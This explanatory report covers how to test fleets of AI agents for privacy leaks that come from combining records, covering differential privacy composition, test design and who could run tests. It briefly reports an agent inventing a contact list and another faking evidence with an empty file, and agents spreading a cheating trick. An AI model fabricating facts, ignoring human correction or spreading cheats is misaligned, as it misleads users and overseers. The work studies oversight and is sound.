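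A fleet test should count false discoveries as well as correct ones, because a shared store can spread a false fact as easily as a true one. This happened in mid-2025 in the AI Village, a long-running experiment in which agents from several developers share a chat and files. An agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look it up. The Claude agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it was not real.

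The monitoring gap is still partly a forecast, because the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected their agents by design, apart from coding tools that start helper agents. Closing the gap could create a new privacy problem, since a monitor that combines everyone's records has to collect the facts that the organisations kept apart. Reid and colleagues mention a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. The result is encouraging, but banks already know roughly what fraud looks like, and nobody has a similar description of every dangerous combination of private facts.

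### Adding up disclosures with differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits combined disclosure without requiring anyone to guess which facts are dangerous together. It applies to the procedure that releases information. A procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases that differ only in one person's record and any set of possible outputs,

P(output in the set, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(output in the set, without the record)

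and the same is true with the two databases swapped. (This ε measures something different from the one in Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's chains.) The usual method is to add random noise. A clinic that publishes its number of asthma patients can reach an ε of 0.5 by adding noise that averages 2 patients in size.

Suppose an observer wonders whether Ana's record is in the clinic's database. The published number can change the observer's odds by at most a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.6. This limit holds whatever else the observer knows, so the clinic doesn't have to list what everyone might already know.

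Under *basic composition*, the basic rule for combining releases, losses about the same person add up. Twenty releases at 0.5 each total 10, and the limit on the change in odds rises to e^10, or about 22,000. If the observer started with odds of 1 to 1,000 that Ana was in the database, one release could raise them to at most about 1 to 600, while twenty could raise them to about 22 to 1. This is a worst case, but an observer can still learn more from twenty releases that answer the same question than from one, because averaging them cancels some of the noise. To keep the total at 0.5, the clinic would have to limit each release to 0.025, and its average error would grow from 2 patients to 40.

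Simple addition often overstates the loss, as *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes, so practitioners generally use tighter methods. These help most when there are many small releases. For 1,000 releases at 0.01 each, addition gives a total of 10, while a standard theorem with a one-in-a-million allowance for failure gives about 1.8. With the same allowance, the theorem gives no improvement for twenty releases at 0.5 each.

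The twenty releases could also come from twenty companies. If each company holds records on different people, no person's total exceeds 0.5. If they all hold Ana's record, her total is 10, even though every company can truthfully say that its own release added only 0.5. Someone would have to track the total across all the companies, which is hard even within one company. *Agents That Know Too Much* describes tracking it across one agent's whole session as a problem that is still open.

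Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau already use differential privacy, but a lack of standards makes it hard to judge sellers' promises, according to the American standards agency NIST. NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), to help people judge them.

Free-text answers rarely carry a guarantee of differential privacy, partly because many of them are useful only if they depend on one person's record. If John asks where his parcel is, an answer that would be almost the same without his record won't help him. Differential privacy suits statistics about groups much better.

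Longer answers can also increase the privacy loss, because a language model writes one token at a time and each token that depends on private records can add to it. By simple addition, 200 tokens at 0.05 each total 10. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) points out that in a longer exchange the guarantee has to cover the whole transcript. Computation has been another obstacle. *InvisibleInk* (2025), which presents a method that needs less of it, reports that earlier methods needed at least 100 times the normal amount to produce usable text. It is also often unclear what counts as one person's record, since facts about that person may be scattered through other people's emails.

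A company can avoid some of these difficulties by using differential privacy to create artificial records and letting its agents read only those. The agents can then answer any number of questions without adding to the privacy loss, but they can't answer questions about a particular customer, such as where John's parcel is.

### What a fleet test would have to specify

When no such guarantee is available, someone has to test what the fleet can work out. The tester must first decide where the fleet's boundary lies and who can share what with whom. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, notes that testing single drones reveals little about a swarm, but that there is hardly any guidance on when to evaluate the group instead. As John's case shows, the boundary should include anyone who can question several agents. It should also include places where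 agents could leave messages for one another, such as the public wiki that OpenAI's agents used. Agents and connections change after release, so testers need to record the setup they tested and repeat the test when it changes.

The test should compare agents working alone, agents given all the information, and agents that communicate with each other, as HiddenBench does. Every condition also needs the same total computing budget, or a group may score higher just because it used more computation.

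*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) makes this comparison more precise with harmless invented cases. In one type of case, one agent knows an error code and another has a manual with 16 or 64 service decisions. The researchers generated the cases from known probabilities, so they can calculate the best possible answer exactly rather than using a model's answer as the standard. They also give the complete information to a final reader, which helps show whether a wrong answer came from a poor message or from poor reading. In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) similarly recommend judging communication by the complete decisions it supports, not only by message length.

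A test at one fleet size can understate or overstate how well a larger fleet would perform. A server that needs twenty phones to report shaking would appear not to work in a test with ten, while AI groups that talk freely often do worse as they grow. The number of accounts is also a poor measure of fleet size. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook. Agents that share an owner, a model and the same sources may contribute few separate observations, so a tester should also report the number of owners, models and sources.

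Groups can also produce different results from the same starting conditions, so each test needs many runs. Measuring a success rate to within 5 percentage points can take about 400 runs, so testing three conditions at four group sizes would take about 4,800. Reid and colleagues say that some group failures appear only after many rounds of interaction. They recommend starting with a few agents in a sandbox and adding more as the tester learns how they behave.

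The tester should also state the observer's auxiliary knowledge, which Patil and colleagues included in their model of compositional leakage. A sensible test would repeat the same questions with no background knowledge, with public information, and with what an insider might know. Giving the observer a correct plan, as Patil and colleagues did, prevents a fleet from looking safe only because the observer planned poorly.

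A tester can do all of this without putting real people at risk by using invented records, as Patil and colleagues did. The records need realistic connections, which AgentLeak's random numbers lacked. Even realistic invented records contain only the connections that someone put there, so a tester can use them to learn whether a fleet finds a known connection, but not how many unknown ones a real company's records contain.

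Volunteers, like those in the dossier study, can supply real connections. But their records also describe relatives and colleagues who never agreed to take part, so a tester would have to remove those people from the records or ask for their consent too.

### Whether one fully informed model is enough

Thousands of group runs would be expensive, and there is a mathematical argument that most of them are unnecessary. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, let Y be the right answer, C everything the agents know, and M the messages they exchange. The agents write M from C, so

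I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is mutual information, as before. The messages can't tell a reader more about the answer than the complete data can. Someone with the complete data could write the same messages and then do whatever the group would have done with them, so that person's best possible result is at least as good as the group's.

Others have reached the same limit in different ways. *Multi-agent decision making* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that voting and debate are no more informative than the agents' combined private information. Ao and colleagues proved that, unless new information arrives from outside, a network of agents cannot beat a central decision maker that has the same information and reasons perfectly. Anchan and Sen describe that proof in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), where they look for conditions under which groups still win.

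Tran and Kiela also tested one agent against five kinds of team on questions that required several facts. With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 39% correct and debate, the best kind of team, averaged 38%. With 100 tokens, debate averaged 37% and the single agent 29%, but they consider that budget too small for useful reasoning. They report that at every larger budget the single agent did best or was statistically tied with the best. Every team started with the whole question, so these experiments compared ways of dividing labour. The case for using one informed model to test pooled observations is based on the theorem and on results such as HiddenBench's.

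The test is also realistic, because a company that holds all its agents' records, or a thief who stole them, could give everything to one model in the same way.

The theorem assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything it reads, which real models don't. Anchan and Sen measured how one model's accuracy fell as it worked through a long ledger, and how much information it lost when it handed over to a fresh copy. They used these figures to predict that splitting the work into five-step pieces would beat a single agent on ledgers longer than about 10 steps. It did at all three lengths they tried (20, 50 and 100 steps). They tested only one model on one task, and *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) reports that the advantage of splitting shrinks or reverses for stronger models.

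Better models therefore strengthen the case for testing one informed agent, as long as it can read all the records at once. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves that a central reader does at least as well as any hierarchy, and explains that hierarchies matter because a model can read only so much at once. A million customer conversations would far exceed that limit. A tester can instead give the model a tool to search the records, but the model then has to come up with the right searches.

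A more basic objection is that some observations exist only because the instances communicated. Suppose one wildlife camera records a lynx heading north and signals a second camera to turn towards the path. The second camera then records the lynx's den. Without that signal, the cameras' combined recordings would not include the den, and a model given those recordings could not find it. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the fleet gained new information while it was working. A test on stored data will miss any capability that depends on one instance directing where another looks next.

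A test of one informed model also can't show what agents will do by themselves. Most agents on Moltbook ignored facts they could easily have combined, while Google DeepMind's agents quickly spread a cheating trick. A company worried about accidents needs to know which group its own agents resemble.

Sometimes nobody can assemble the complete data. Competing companies won't share their customer records for a test, and the law may forbid them to. Even inside one company, joining the real records to see what can be inferred from them could cause the disclosure the company wants to prevent.

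If one organisation already holds all of a fleet's records, a tester should still start with the fully informed model, which has access to all of them. If that model has enough tokens and good search tools and can't find the private fact, agents with fragments of the same records are unlikely to find it. This reasoning fails when instances can direct one another's observations or when the data belong to several owners. In those cases, a tester has to run the group, even if some of its members are simulated.

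### Limiting what agents can combine

Both kinds of test cover only the questions that someone thought to ask. A limit on data sharing also protects against questions nobody thought of, which is a reason to work on limits before tests. For instance, Android's cap on motion sensor readings hides most speech without anyone having to list the conversations that need protection.

Reid and colleagues describe a limit of this kind for AI agents. The agents work with placeholders instead of names, birth dates or account numbers. A separate program keeps the real values and inserts one only after checking that the recipient is allowed to see it. This would help John only if each agent used a different placeholder for him, because anyone who collected answers with the same placeholder could still link the records and might learn his name from a parcel.

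Unlike tests, limits can prevent useful work. Google could not detect earthquakes if phones did not share their readings, and doctors, fraud investigators and journalists all have good reasons to combine records. Limits also don't affect information that is already public. And they can fail unnoticed, as Android's cap did on some phones until researchers tested it.

The best candidates for strict limits are records that nobody has a good reason to combine, such as a shop's sales and an insurer's claims. Testing is simpler for these records because it only requires checking that the limit works. When people want the combined data, as with earthquake alerts, they have to ask what else the data reveal.

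### Who could run such tests

A company that controls all its agents is in the best position to test them. It knows which agent can read which records, and it can build a copy of the system with invented customer data. It needs complete logs of messages, shared memory and files, because checking only the final answers would miss most of the leaks that AgentLeak found.

AI developers can run thousands of instances and know their models well, but they can't test every customer's arrangement. They could test a few common ones and publish the results for each, but customers would still have to check their own.

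An independent evaluator such as METR would need permission to run many instances at once, for long enough to complete the repeated runs. It would also need the software that connects the agents and a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Access to real records is harder to justify, but the evaluator could run the test on the company's own computers and take away only the scores.

When agents from several companies interact on one platform, its operator could make joint testing a condition of entry. Reid and colleagues suggest that each participant sign the logs of its own agents' actions, so that investigators can later combine them and trust that nobody has altered them. A regulator could require the same of companies that don't volunteer.

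Existing security standards offer limited help. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to groups of agents. On data leakage, the frameworks averaged 1.34 on a three-point scale, well below the researchers' minimum of 2. The score is only a rough guide, because a small organisation produced the list of threats with the help of AI.

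Nobody can require the owners of agents on the open internet to take part in a test. Reid and colleagues say the infrastructure for monitoring whole populations of those agents doesn't exist yet. Researchers can still post harmless questions, as they did on Moltbook, but they will see only the answers that agents give publicly.
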